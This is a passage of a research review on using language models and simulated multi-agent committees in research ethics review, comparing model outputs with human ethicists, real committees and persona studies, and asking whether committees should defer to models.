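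*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing groups of models chosen for diversity against other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests, but by at most 4.3 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was on a very hard exam, where, per 100 questions, the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more undecided. In an ethics committee, an undecided vote could be useful if the protocol then goes to people for review.

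Models from different companies can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. It is better to choose members by measuring their errors, though this requires a large set of cases that people have already judged. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models that were individually weaker but less redundant. The panels became 25% to 56% more diverse by the researchers' measure, and slightly more accurate.

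Mixing models can also let weak members outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A hospital using a mixed committee would also have to send its unpublished protocols to several companies or run several models itself.

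### An appointed dissenter

A committee could tell one agent to argue against whatever the majority favours. The closest evidence comes from a round of debate in Coburn and colleagues' medical system. Every agent had to question a colleague's diagnosis, cite evidence against it or suggest one that a colleague had missed. About 11% of the correct diagnoses won the group's support only during this round. The share was 35% in cases where a single answer had contained no correct diagnosis.

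This is encouraging for difficult protocols, but the researchers didn't test the system without the challenges, so other parts of the debate may explain the result. On the easiest quarter of cases, the system's precision was 8.3 percentage points lower than that of a single answer. An agent told to object will also object to a sound study, so a committee would have to judge its arguments and not count its vote.

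### Recorded minority views

Zhu and colleagues recommend showing users the votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions. They did not test whether this helps doctors, but Kohli's results suggest that disagreement is a useful warning. The majority answer was right 91% of the time when all nine models agreed, but only 63% of the time when they didn't. On the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, so a record of every vote would nearly always have included the right answer.

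Someone still has to pick out the correct minority verdicts from the wrong ones, which takes a lot of human time. Recording dissent also works less well for a committee on a single model, because its members will disagree less often when they are wrong. The record needs each agent's first private verdict as well as the final vote, because an agent that has given in to the majority no longer appears as a minority in that vote.

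## Language models and human ethicists reviewing the same research proposals

There is little point in simulating a committee unless it does better than a single model with no assigned role. In recent studies, single models raised many of the same issues as human ethicists, caught most of the problems that a researcher had planted in invented proposals, and were good at extracting facts. None of these studies compared a model's verdict with a real committee's.

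The models tested date from 2023 to 2025. Today's strongest models are much better, so some of the mistakes described here may no longer occur. But the gaps in the tests would matter just as much with a newer model.

### Two ethicists and two models on the "Sephora Kids"

"Sephora Kids" are children who promote beauty products on YouTube and TikTok. A computational social science group planned to collect their videos automatically, transcribe them and study how the language about make-up changed after 2020. The group would keep public usernames but no other identifying details. Its IRB had already approved the project as exempt.

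*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, October 2025) compares reviews of a 1,700-word (approximately) version of this proposal by two ethicists and two models. Both ethicists have doctorates in philosophy. One has more than ten years' experience in the ethics of clinical trials, and the other has served on institutional ethics committees for more than five years. The models were the free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each reviewed the proposal five times.

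The human ethicists and the models got nearly the same instructions. They were to list the main ethical issues, assess how well the proposal dealt with each one, and suggest improvements in 500 to 1,000 words. The prompt did not assign the models a role, such as ethicist, so their reports show what models do without one.

Two of the authors then sorted the issues in all 12 reports:

| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5) | Claude (of 5) |
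|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the data | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Justification for not asking for consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Unfair selection of subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Openness about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance with the platforms' rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit between question and methods | 1 | 0 | 2 |
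| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is human-subjects research at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan for sharing the findings | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The paper contradicts itself on the plan for sharing the findings. The figures here come from its text, because they fit the reported average of 7.6 issues per model report and those in its own table do not. The text also credits the ethicists with 11 issues between them, but its lists contain 12.)

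The first ethicist raised five issues and the second raised ten, with only three in common. The average GPT-4o report included 3.0 of the first ethicist's issues and 6.2 of the second's, and the average Claude report included 3.4 and 5.6, respectively. By this measure, each model matched each ethicist at least as well as the other ethicist did. However, longer lists tend to overlap more with other lists, and the models' lists were longer than the first ethicist's.

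Only the first ethicist asked whether the study involves human subjects at all, which may be the most important question in the table. If analysing public videos doesn't count as research on human subjects, the researchers have no consent requirement to waive. All ten model reports covered the justification for not asking for consent, a standard issue, but none addressed whether it applied.

The issues that only the models raised are more routine. Seven of the ten reports mentioned data security, although the proposal already promised secure storage. Some may have mentioned it to request more detail, and others because it is on a standard list. The table doesn't show which, because it records only whether a report raised an issue. Praise for the privacy protections would count the same as criticism of them.

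### How much the instructions supplied

The instructions suggested seven categories: consent, risks and benefits, privacy, vulnerable groups, scientific validity, fair selection of subjects and conflicts of interest. A program that copied this list would match about five of the ethicists' 12 issues. The average model report matched about six. The ethicists had the same list, so the four issues that appeared in every model report are only weak evidence that models and people reason in similar ways.

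Harm to the community is better evidence. It wasn't on the list, but one of the ethicists raised it, and it appeared in eight of the ten model reports.

Hey and colleagues judged the model reports credible and close to expert reviews in quality and structure, but they did not have independent experts rate the reports without knowing who wrote them. They also note that a good review of a harmless study might list no issues. Every model report on this proposal listed between six and nine, which they attribute to the length of answer that models tend to produce. If they are right, the models would also list about eight issues for a study with none worth mentioning.

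The comparison provides a rough target for a simulated committee. The five GPT-4o reports together covered eight of the ethicists' 12 issues, the five Claude reports covered nine, and all ten reports combined covered ten. Five expert agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore have to cover more than nine issues before any improvement could be attributed to their roles. They might do so if a lawyer agent checked whether the rules on human subjects apply, but adding a line to the ordinary prompt that tells the model to check this first might work just as well.

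The study covers only one proposal, for social-media research, which is unlike the clinical research that many committees review. However, the study includes human reviewers, which Mirror's two published committee cases lack.

### EthicAlly and the planted problems

Grohmann's *EthicAlly* (2025) tested one model on more proposals, but without human reviewers for comparison. Grohmann heads the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation, and built EthicAlly to help social scientists prepare their applications. A researcher enters a proposal, the field and the country on a website. Within about a minute, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, returns a report with recommendations and a risk score from 1 to 5.

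Grohmann asked Claude to write EthicAlly's prompt, reasoning that the model could best identify what information it needed, and then revised the result. The first version assigns a mild role, an AI assistant specialized in ethics reviews, followed by a long list of things to check.

To test EthicAlly, Grohmann made up 25 research settings, some based on real applications, and chose an ethical problem for each. ChatGPT-4o then wrote the proposals, with instructions to hide the problem as if trying to deceive the committee. The problems ranged from missing translations of participant information to disguised conversion therapy for gay and transgender people. EthicAlly's reports identified the planted problem in 24 of the 25 cases.

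EthicAlly's one miss is debatable. The proposal offered homeless people incentives to join the labour market, and EthicAlly classified it as harmless. Grohmann saw the incentives as pressure to conform to a conventional life, but concedes that many human reviewers would also have considered the proposal harmless.

Every proposal was supposed to contain a problem, and Grohmann reports no sound proposals for comparison. The 24 hits therefore measure recall for the planted problems, not precision. EthicAlly could have achieved the same score while objecting just as strongly to harmless studies.

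A long report has many chances to include the planted problem, as EthicAlly's report on one of the proposals shows. A surgeon who runs a ward wants to interview its patients. The proposal promises that refusing will not affect their care, but patients who depend on the surgeon may still feel unable to say no. EthicAlly flagged this problem, gave the study the highest risk score and classed it as unapprovable in its current form. It also listed five other numbered issues and five missing documents or plans. One of those issues was privacy on the ward, although the interviews would take place in a private room.

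The prompt may also have helped, because its first version included an instruction to consider conflicts of interest and the power dynamics between researchers and participants. The surgeon's proposal involves both.

Grohmann could test EthicAlly's precision by changing a few words in each proposal. For example, in a second version of the surgeon's study, a researcher with no role in the patients' care would recruit and interview them. If the risk score fell from 5 to 1 or 2, EthicAlly would be responding to the problem itself, but if it stayed at 4 or 5, the original score would be weak evidence that EthicAlly had detected the problem.

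EthicAlly adapted its advice in at least one difficult case, a proposal for fieldwork with undocumented migrants hiding from the police at a European border. The usual rules require signed consent, but a signed form could put these participants in danger. EthicAlly accepted spoken consent through an interpreter instead and suggested checking several times that people still wanted to take part.

Because one language model wrote the proposals and another reviewed them, the problems may have been easier to recognize than those in real applications, which can be vague or badly organized. Grohmann acknowledges this and plans to use proposals written by people.

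### Extracting facts and checking paperwork

A model has to get the facts of a protocol right before it can judge it. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in Japanese and deliberately left ethical judgement for later. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024, each performed four extraction tasks ten times on one fictional cancer-drug trial from the health ministry's training materials.

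Both models extracted the research design, risks and benefits correctly every time. On the study's aims and background, GPT-4o was fully accurate in eight of ten runs and GPT-4 in three, and the other runs had minor errors. One error was shortening "trastuzumab BS", the name of a biosimilar (a close copy of a biological drug), to "trastuzumab", the name of the original product.

Fukataki and colleagues rated both models' reproducibility as high on every task, but they used a generous definition, under which a task qualified if at least eight of its ten outputs agreed fully or partly with the protocol. This measures how often the output was roughly right rather than how closely the ten outputs matched one another. GPT-4 therefore counted as highly reproducible on the aims and background, although only three of its runs were fully accurate.

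The pilot also accidentally compares assigning a role with giving precise instructions. Over ten runs with a prompt that began "You are an IRB reviewer", GPT-4o listed between three and eight benefits to participants, including the protection of personal information and compensation for health risks. With the other prompt, which specified the sections of the protocol to read and the output, it listed the same two benefits every time.

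The prompts differed in several ways, so the assigned title wasn't necessarily harmful. But it did not stop the model from counting ordinary safeguards as benefits, which could make a trial look better than it is. For a task like this, telling a model what to examine seems more useful than giving it a title.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested an even more clerical job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot checked the information sheets for participants in six clinical trials against the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority. The 32 queries covered such matters as whether the sheet defines its abbreviations and whether it says where to send complaints. Two reviewers, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated the results:

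| Model | Average processing time | Answers rated "very good" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 minutes | 78% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 minutes | 57% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23 minutes | 45% |

Claude was also the most accurate model, caught the most departures from the guidance and made up the least information. Because models from the same period differed this much, a committee should test the specific product it plans to use.

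These checks suit a single model well because a person can verify the answers to most of the queries by opening the document. A panel of six professions would add little to tasks such as finding an undefined abbreviation.

### A model trained for one committee

Porsdam Mann et al. accept that general models miss things, citing an early test in which four models found several ethical issues in each of seven case studies but also made key omissions. To address this, they propose adapting a model in two stages, first to the literature and rules of ethics review and then to one committee's policies and past decisions. The model could also search the committee's records while it worked.

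They propose four uses. The model could screen new applications for missing information and suggest which kind of review each needs, write a preliminary report for the human reviewer, compare a proposed decision with earlier ones, and answer members' questions during a meeting. For example, if the committee had refused to let another study pay teenagers $300, the model would flag that refusal before the members approved the same payment in the sleep-app study. The members could still approve it, but they would have to explain why the two decisions differed.

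One objection to training a model on past decisions is that they may be bad ones. Grohmann notes that a committee with a prejudice against interview-based research would pass it on to the model. The Kyrgyz committee often failed to flag critical deficiencies, so a model trained on its letters might learn to overlook them too. Joel Seah, a co-author of the paper by Porsdam Mann et al., replies in an interview about it that past decisions should inform a committee without binding it, and that committees should audit their records for bias. He adds that developers can measure and correct bias more easily in a model than in a person. This is a fair point, but an audit still needs someone who can recognize a bad decision.

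Members may also read less carefully once a model has produced a confidently worded report. Porsdam Mann et al. suggest training members to question the output, adding reminders that the model can be wrong, and setting rules for when human judgement takes precedence. They offer no evidence that reminders work. It would probably be safer for members to write down their own concerns before they open the model's report, for the same reason that simulated agents should review privately before a debate. This would reduce the time saved by using the model.

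Commercial pressure could make that safeguard unpopular. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports critics' fears that for-profit boards would put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that Seah expects such boards to be among the first to use these tools because they can afford to build them quickly.

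### Whether a committee should defer to a model

In these proposals, the model does preparatory work and people make the judgements. Seah (2025), in *Should Research Ethics Committees Defer to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and asks whether a good enough model should guide the ethical judgement itself. This is work in progress, presented at a bioethics conference in December 2025. The slides, Seah's *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

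1. Committees ought to make appropriate ethical judgements.
2. Such judgements require moral expertise.
3. Committees currently lack that expertise.
4. There are good reasons to believe that some AI systems will have more of it than most committees.
5. Committees should therefore use such a system to assist them.

The conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. A committee that gets help from a model can still reject its advice, whereas deferring means accepting the advice even when the members would have decided otherwise. To argue for deference, Seah would need the further premise that the committee makes better decisions when it follows the model's advice than when its members weigh that advice themselves.

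The third premise has some support. Many committees appoint doctors, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people but no ethicist, and US rules don't require one. It is less certain that they need one. Seah defines moral expertise as the knowledge and skill to identify and weigh competing moral considerations, and argues that intuition and experience aren't enough for some studies, such as a country's first trial that deliberately infects volunteers. That is plausible for rare and difficult studies, but for a routine survey, a careful nurse and a sensible lay member may have all the expertise the committee needs. Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence about which members make a board effective.

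The fourth premise depends on how well models perform, and tests so far cover only part of what it requires. Hey and colleagues showed that models list many of the issues that ethicists list, and Grohmann showed that a model can recognize planted problems. Neither study tested how well a model weighs one consideration against another. In the sleep-app study, it is fairly easy to raise the location data as a privacy issue, but difficult to decide whether the knowledge gained justifies tracking where teenagers sleep.

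Seah also warns that committee members may not have the training in ethics to evaluate a model's advice, whereas doctors usually have the medical training to evaluate advice from an AI system. The committees that would gain most from a model's expertise are therefore the least able to notice when it is wrong.

People often rely sensibly on experts they can't check, as when a patient who doesn't understand surgery chooses a surgeon with a good record. Seah accordingly wants developers to validate ethics-review models to the standard expected of clinical AI before committees rely on them. Such validation is realistic for detecting missing documents and planted flaws, but much harder for the judgements Seah has in mind. A surgeon's record consists of outcomes that people can count, whereas Hey and colleagues note that no fully objective standard exists for a good ethics review. The two ethicists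 in their study agreed on only three of 12 issues.

The simplest objection is that a committee without an ethicist should appoint one. Seah agrees, and defends deferring to a model only until that happens. This also answers the worry about lost skills, since a temporary measure would do less damage. However, a cheap stopgap could remove the pressure to appoint anyone. To prevent that, a hospital that adopted a model on these terms could set a date for filling the seat.

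Seah answers worries about accuracy by saying that people make mistakes too, especially busy clinicians who review protocols on top of their other duties. This is a good reason to compare models with real committees of tired reviewers rather than ideal ones.

### What people gain by deliberating together

Some critics would object even to a very accurate model. Porsdam Mann et al. describe the view that humans should weigh risks to some people against benefits to others, and that a committee abandons its moral responsibility if it hands this task to a model. Kaebnick, of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, ends an essay by calling for humans to be in the loop. One reader praised the essay's conclusion for valuing the process of moral deliberation itself.

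This view combines two claims that need different answers. The first is that deliberation improves decisions, because members correct each other and learn from the discussion. If deliberation matters for that reason, evidence could show that a model makes better decisions. The Conversation's *AI could transform ethics committees* argues for using any tool that improves ethical decisions. Real meetings also fall short of the ideal, and many members contributed little in those that Candilis and colleagues studied. A model that handled the paperwork might leave more time for proper discussion.

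The other claim is that people who take risks for research are owed a decision made by other people, who can be held responsible for it. Greater accuracy doesn't answer this claim, just as accuracy alone wouldn't justify replacing a jury with a machine. Seah's own distinction between trust and reliance supports the claim. On that view, it is appropriate to rely on an AI system but not to trust it as one would a person, because nobody can hold it accountable.

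Members who deferred to the model would still be formally accountable, since they chose it and signed the decision. But if a teenager in the sleep-app study came to harm, the family could reasonably ask why the members had considered the risk acceptable, and they could say only that the model usually gets these things right. They could have explained the decision if they had used the model's report to think the question through.

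## Simulated professionals compared with real ones

A researcher needs to know what real lawyers, ethicists and lay members do before judging how faithful the simulated ones are. The two ethicists who reviewed the "Sephora Kids" proposal had only three issues in common, so a model could match one closely and the other hardly at all. Members in other roles vary too, and many lay members don't do the job that the guidelines describe.

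### What members bring to a real committee

Tumilty and colleagues found the most evidence on scientists, with 21 of their 38 studies dealing with scientific expertise. Boards mostly thought they had enough expertise, except in less familiar fields such as neuroscience and data science. Several studies found that scientists and doctors dominated the discussion, sometimes leaving lay members with less say.

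Researchers have studied ethicists much less. In the one study that examined their usefulness, other members valued them for noticing things the rest had missed and for teaching the board. Other researchers who observed committees saw little explicit ethical analysis. Apart from weighing risks against benefits, members mostly discussed how to interpret regulations and how to word the documents for participants. A simulated panel that argues about duty and justice for several rounds may therefore be more philosophical than a real committee.

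None of the 38 studies discussed legal expertise, so researchers will have to collect evidence of how real committee lawyers behave before they can show that a lawyer agent behaves like one.

Lay members have the vaguest role. According to Tumilty and colleagues, most concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for the rest of the protocol. They tend to see their main job as giving a non-scientific view, and fewer see themselves as advocates for vulnerable people or a particular community. In one British study, some committee members couldn't say clearly whether they counted as lay or expert. Non-scientists often described themselves as lacking expertise, whereas members of separate community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their communities.

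Lay members appear more committed in Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, which reports on interviews with 32 of them in 2000. Representing research subjects was one of their main reasons for joining, though some also described intimidation and disrespect from scientists on the board. Members who want to speak for participants may not do so in meetings. Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 meetings at large US medical research centres and found that community members were seldom a study's primary reviewer and felt hesitant about taking on that role.

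Mirror's social representative is responsible for fairness, effects on society and the protection of vulnerable people. This role is closer to the lay member described in the guidelines than to the typical lay member in these studies, who would have spent much of their time on the consent form. A designer has to choose which of the two the agent should imitate.

### How lay people judge risk

Lay people seem to judge risk differently from the regulations. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than US federal rules would. In *Surrogate consent for critical care research*, members of the public considered studies on unconscious intensive-care patients. Of 305 people, 78 called a study that only drew blood high-risk and 105 said the same of a study of mattresses, but 60 considered it low-risk to insert a sensor into a patient's brain.

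People who have taken part in research disagree about its risks. *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* describes interviews with 178 people who had joined early safety tests of drugs. Some said the risk was negligible, while others were deeply afraid of death or serious injury. Many thought their own risk was lower than average.

The risks people worry about can depend on their position. According to *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, a review of studies on trials that compare treatments in routine care, ethics committee members tend to focus on regulatory obligations. Some researchers stress that the treatments are routine and see little need for extra safeguards. Patients often worry more about openness and control over their data than about direct clinical harm. In the sleep-app study, the company that keeps the data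 would therefore be one of a patient's main concerns.

Members of the same profession can disagree about risk. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, experts from US institutional review boards (IRBs) disagreed fundamentally about research that uses only existing data. One wrote that some conservative institutions would rate a study as more than minimal risk when others would not. A single "IRB member" persona could represent only one side of that disagreement.

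### A scientist in the community seat

A member's title can also be a poor guide to their viewpoint. *Community Member's Perspective* (2020) describes how Butcher joined the board of Ochsner, a US hospital group, as a community member. Butcher was a retired research scientist with more than 50 years' experience, including 25 years on similar boards representing the institutions' scientists. Butcher had also worked at Ochsner for a time after Hurricane Katrina and submitted research proposals to its board. Butcher volunteered after talking to their own doctor, who headed the board at the time.

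Butcher, a retired immunologist serving as a community member, took the job seriously and made sensible points about it, such as that $50 may be a large inducement to a struggling student and none to a successful businessperson. Butcher could also follow a gene-therapy protocol. But a model told to act as a community member would be unlikely to portray a retired immunologist, and few people who object to lay members' deference to scientists would want one in that role.

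Butcher acknowledges that many of the board's outside members lack this background. Tumilty and colleagues found reports of the same problem elsewhere, with lay members who were retired doctors or scientists, or had close ties to the university whose board they joined. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman interviewed 46 board leaders, staff and members, partly to find out whom, if anyone, community members represent.

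### Twelve committees and one protocol

Whole committees also differ. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to 12 British committees whose members didn't know about the other submissions. The trial would compare two common ways of caring for premature babies during a blood transfusion: stopping their milk feeds or continuing them. It used opt-out consent, so a baby would take part unless the parents refused.

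No committee objected to the plan to collect data from existing patient records. Ten raised concerns about telling parents that ordinary care might carry more risk than the trial, and nine about opt-out consent. After the researchers replied to their questions, nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes of two further exercises, in which the committees knew that others were reviewing the same study. In one exercise, 15 committees reviewed a study that tested Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. They raised 130 themes between them, but only eight came up in more than half of the committees. Individual committees raised between nine and 37 themes. In the other exercise, 20 committees reviewed a study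 that tested a box in which a newborn could sleep safely in the parents' bed. They raised 87 themes between them, 14 of which came up in at least half of the committees.

These numbers probably overstate the ethical disagreement. Trace and Kolstoe counted neutral and positive comments as well as objections, and most of the less common themes in the herbal exercise concerned paperwork, such as the wording of an information sheet. In both exercises, the committees couldn't question the researchers, who might have settled some points quickly.

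The verdicts provide a useful yardstick for simulations. Gale and colleagues' 12 committees form 66 possible pairs. In 36 pairs both committees approved the trial and in three both rejected it, so two committees picked at random would agree 59% of the time. The same calculation works for the other two exercises:

| Study under review | Verdicts | Two random committees agree | A program that always gives the commonest verdict agrees |
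|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 9 approvals, 3 rejections | 59% | 75% |
| Herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 60% |
| Sleeping box | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 75% |

As with the Kyrgyz committee's decisions, a program could score well without reading the application, and here it would agree with a real committee more often than another real committee would. A low score can also mislead, because a simulated committee that misses most of the themes one real committee listed may be doing no worse than another real committee would.

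In one of Mirror's two published cases, its output included a request for safety evidence on a herbal formula, while the outputs of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did not. In the British herbal exercise, ten of the 15 committees commented on worsening infections or on how the researchers would detect side effects. The formula and country were different, but real committees evidently raise this kind of concern often. Mirror's request therefore looks realistic, and many human committees would probably have raised the concern that the other two models missed.

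### Virtual chief executives

Some researchers have tried to make simulated professionals more realistic by basing them on particular people. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, simulated chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. They used software to score each executive's interviews, news coverage and annual-report statements on the five foundations in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

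They first built four versions of 25 executives and gave each version the questionnaire itself. The table shows how well each version's answers correlated with the scores from the leader's texts:

| What the persona contained | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and career | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| The leader's texts | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| Moral scores and personal details | 0.18 | 0.67 |
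| Moral scores and the leader's texts | −0.23 | 0.58 |

The leaders' own words did little to bring the personas' answers in line with the leaders' scores. The third version did best, but its prompt included the scores that the questionnaire was supposed to recover. Its success shows that the model could follow a moral profile, but not that it could imitate a person. The scores may also describe the leaders poorly, since communications staff often help write what executives say in public.

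The researchers then built 181 executives of this third type and gave them six dilemmas about killing one person to save several. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment with 307 people. These were ordinary participants, because real executives are hard to recruit. The virtual executives answered in two ways, either using one moral score at a time or using all five together, and the researchers averaged five runs of each. The next table shows how each foundation correlated with willingness to sacrifice the one person:

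| Foundation | People | Virtual executives, one score at a time | Virtual executives, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fairness | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Loyalty | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Authority | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Purity | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.01 |

The table supports a less favourable reading than Garzon-Vico and colleagues' conclusion that the personas reproduce the structure of human moral reasoning with less intensity. People who cared more about harm or purity were less willing to sacrifice someone. Among the virtual executives, the link with harm disappeared and the link with purity was weak or absent. For the other three moral foundations, the virtual executives were statistically indistinguishable from people, but the human correlations were also close to zero, so there was little to reproduce.

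The researchers suggest that the weaker aversion to harm may be realistic, because executives tend to reason about outcomes. But the study included no real executives for comparison, so the result could equally be a failure of the simulation. The study also didn't test the model without a persona, so the model might have given much the same answers without one.

This gap would be easier to close for simulated ethics committees, because committee members are easier to reach than chief executives and many have years of written reviews. A researcher could build a persona from half of a lawyer's reviews and test whether it raises the same problems the lawyer raised in the other half. The results for the executives suggest that adding the old reviews to the prompt may not be enough on its own.

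### Physicians who split and models that don't

Chandak and colleagues asked 12 models and 25 US physicians to choose between two defensible options in each of 50 clinical dilemmas. Every model answered in the role of an experienced physician.

To compare values as well as choices, the researchers had each option marked +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. The four values were the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm and justice. For each case and value, Δ is the first option's mark minus the second's. They then looked for the weights (w) that best explained how often someone chose the first option (p):

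log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Someone who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when that option does worse on other values, gets a high weight for respecting those wishes. A final step turns the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

By this measure, eight of the 12 models resembled the physicians reasonably well. Their profiles were no further from the physicians' combined profile than those of 95% of individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes 6% to 13% of the weight, while the physicians gave them 44%. But these shares depend on how people mark the options. When other physicians marked the options again, the models kept roughly the same order of closeness to the physicians, but only two of the 12 kept the same ranking of all four values.

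The models did much worse at reproducing disagreement. In the typical case, the physicians' choices were about as divided as an 18-to-7 split, while a typical model gave the same answer all ten times. The models' answers also did not vary more in cases that divided the physicians more; the average correlation between the two was almost exactly zero.

The 12 models' value profiles differed from each other about as much as the physicians' did, and the small difference in variation could easily be due to chance. A panel of different models might therefore show that a case is contentious when a panel of copies of one model would not, although its members may not disagree about the same things as physicians.

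The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, so another group might have had different priorities. Nobody has tested whether giving the models the title "experienced physician" moved their answers closer to the physicians' or further away. In one extra experiment, the researchers dropped the instruction to choose an option but kept the title, and the models were just as consistent.

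### The same verdict with different motives

A simulated person can also reach the same verdict as a human while seeing the situation differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing a health insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

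Two groups of 125 and 742 people had already rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher asked five models the same questions. For each answer, the model was assigned a persona with an age, a gender and, in some cases, student status. The prompt described the persona as a member of the German public with no expertise in ethics, law or psychology, much like a simulated lay committee member.

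Over the four versions of the story, the models' average character ratings correlated strongly with those of the smaller group of people, at 0.90 to 0.95. The motives matched much less well. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

| Rating of the doctor | People | Lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Has good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
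| Acts from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wants to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acts from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wants to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the doctor for reporting the fraud but also suspected the doctor of more hostility towards the colleague. They did not attribute a stronger desire to help others to the doctor, whereas every model did. People who suspected hostility also rated the doctor's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

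Even the high correlations should be read with caution, because each is based on only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 but missed one of the main contrasts in the story, rating a doctor who stayed silent and one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

The details in the personas barely affected the ratings. An age difference of almost 16 years changed the average ratings by at most 0.22 points. This suggests that the randomly assigned genders of Mirror's agents may not have affected their reviews much either, although reviewing a protocol is a very different task. Like the other two comparisons, this one had no version without a persona.

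Ethics committees also have to judge motives. In the sleep-app study, a suspicious parent might ask why the company wants to keep the data after the trial. If simulated lay members judge companies' motives as generously as these models judged the whistleblower's, they may accept an assurance that the parent would question. Nobody has tested this, but a study could easily add questions about the researchers' and the sponsor's motives to a simulated review and put the same questions to real lay members.

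A simulation that predicts only a verdict, such as "approve with changes", would also be of little use to applicants, because they have to respond to the committee's reasons. Trace and Kolstoe cite earlier studies in which committees were fairly consistent in their opinions but inconsistent in their reasons.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that ten real parents and ten simulated ones rate the risk of the sleep-app study from 1 to 5 (the numbers are invented):

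| | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Real parents | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 |
| Simulated parents | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

The averages match exactly, but a committee would learn only from the first row that four parents consider the study very dangerous. Those parents might refuse to take part, or need a much fuller explanation before they could consent. The committee would also want to know whether they had noticed something the others missed.

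Stereotypes can cancel out in the same way. Personas of poorer parents might exaggerate the pull of the $300 payment while personas of richer parents understate it, which would leave the average about right but the estimate for each group wrong. Such exaggeration is plausible, because in Song and colleagues' comparison of questionnaire answers, demographic personas shifted models' values more than three times as far as real groups differ. But Wu and Dreher's personas hardly differed, so a designer can't assume that the error will always be in the same direction.

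A fairer test would have 20 real lay members and 20 runs of a simulated lay member review the same protocol separately. The researcher could compare the range of risk ratings, the flags that only a few reviewers raised and the reasons for each verdict. Comparing two random groups of ten real members would show how close a match to expect from the simulation. If the two human groups share half of their flags, a simulation that shares half with each group agrees with real members as much as they agree with each other.

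### Whether a simulated representative can represent anyone

A simulated social representative that passed this test would be a good source of information about what real ones are likely to think. It might generate a warning that some of the teenagers share a bedroom, so the app could record a brother or sister who never agreed to take part. The committee could check this with a few families, and the warning would be useful whether a person or a model produced it.

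Representing people usually means more than predicting their opinions. A parent on the committee may have a child who could join such a study, or may have to answer to neighbours whose children did. An agent assigned the role of a parent has no such stake in how the study turns out.

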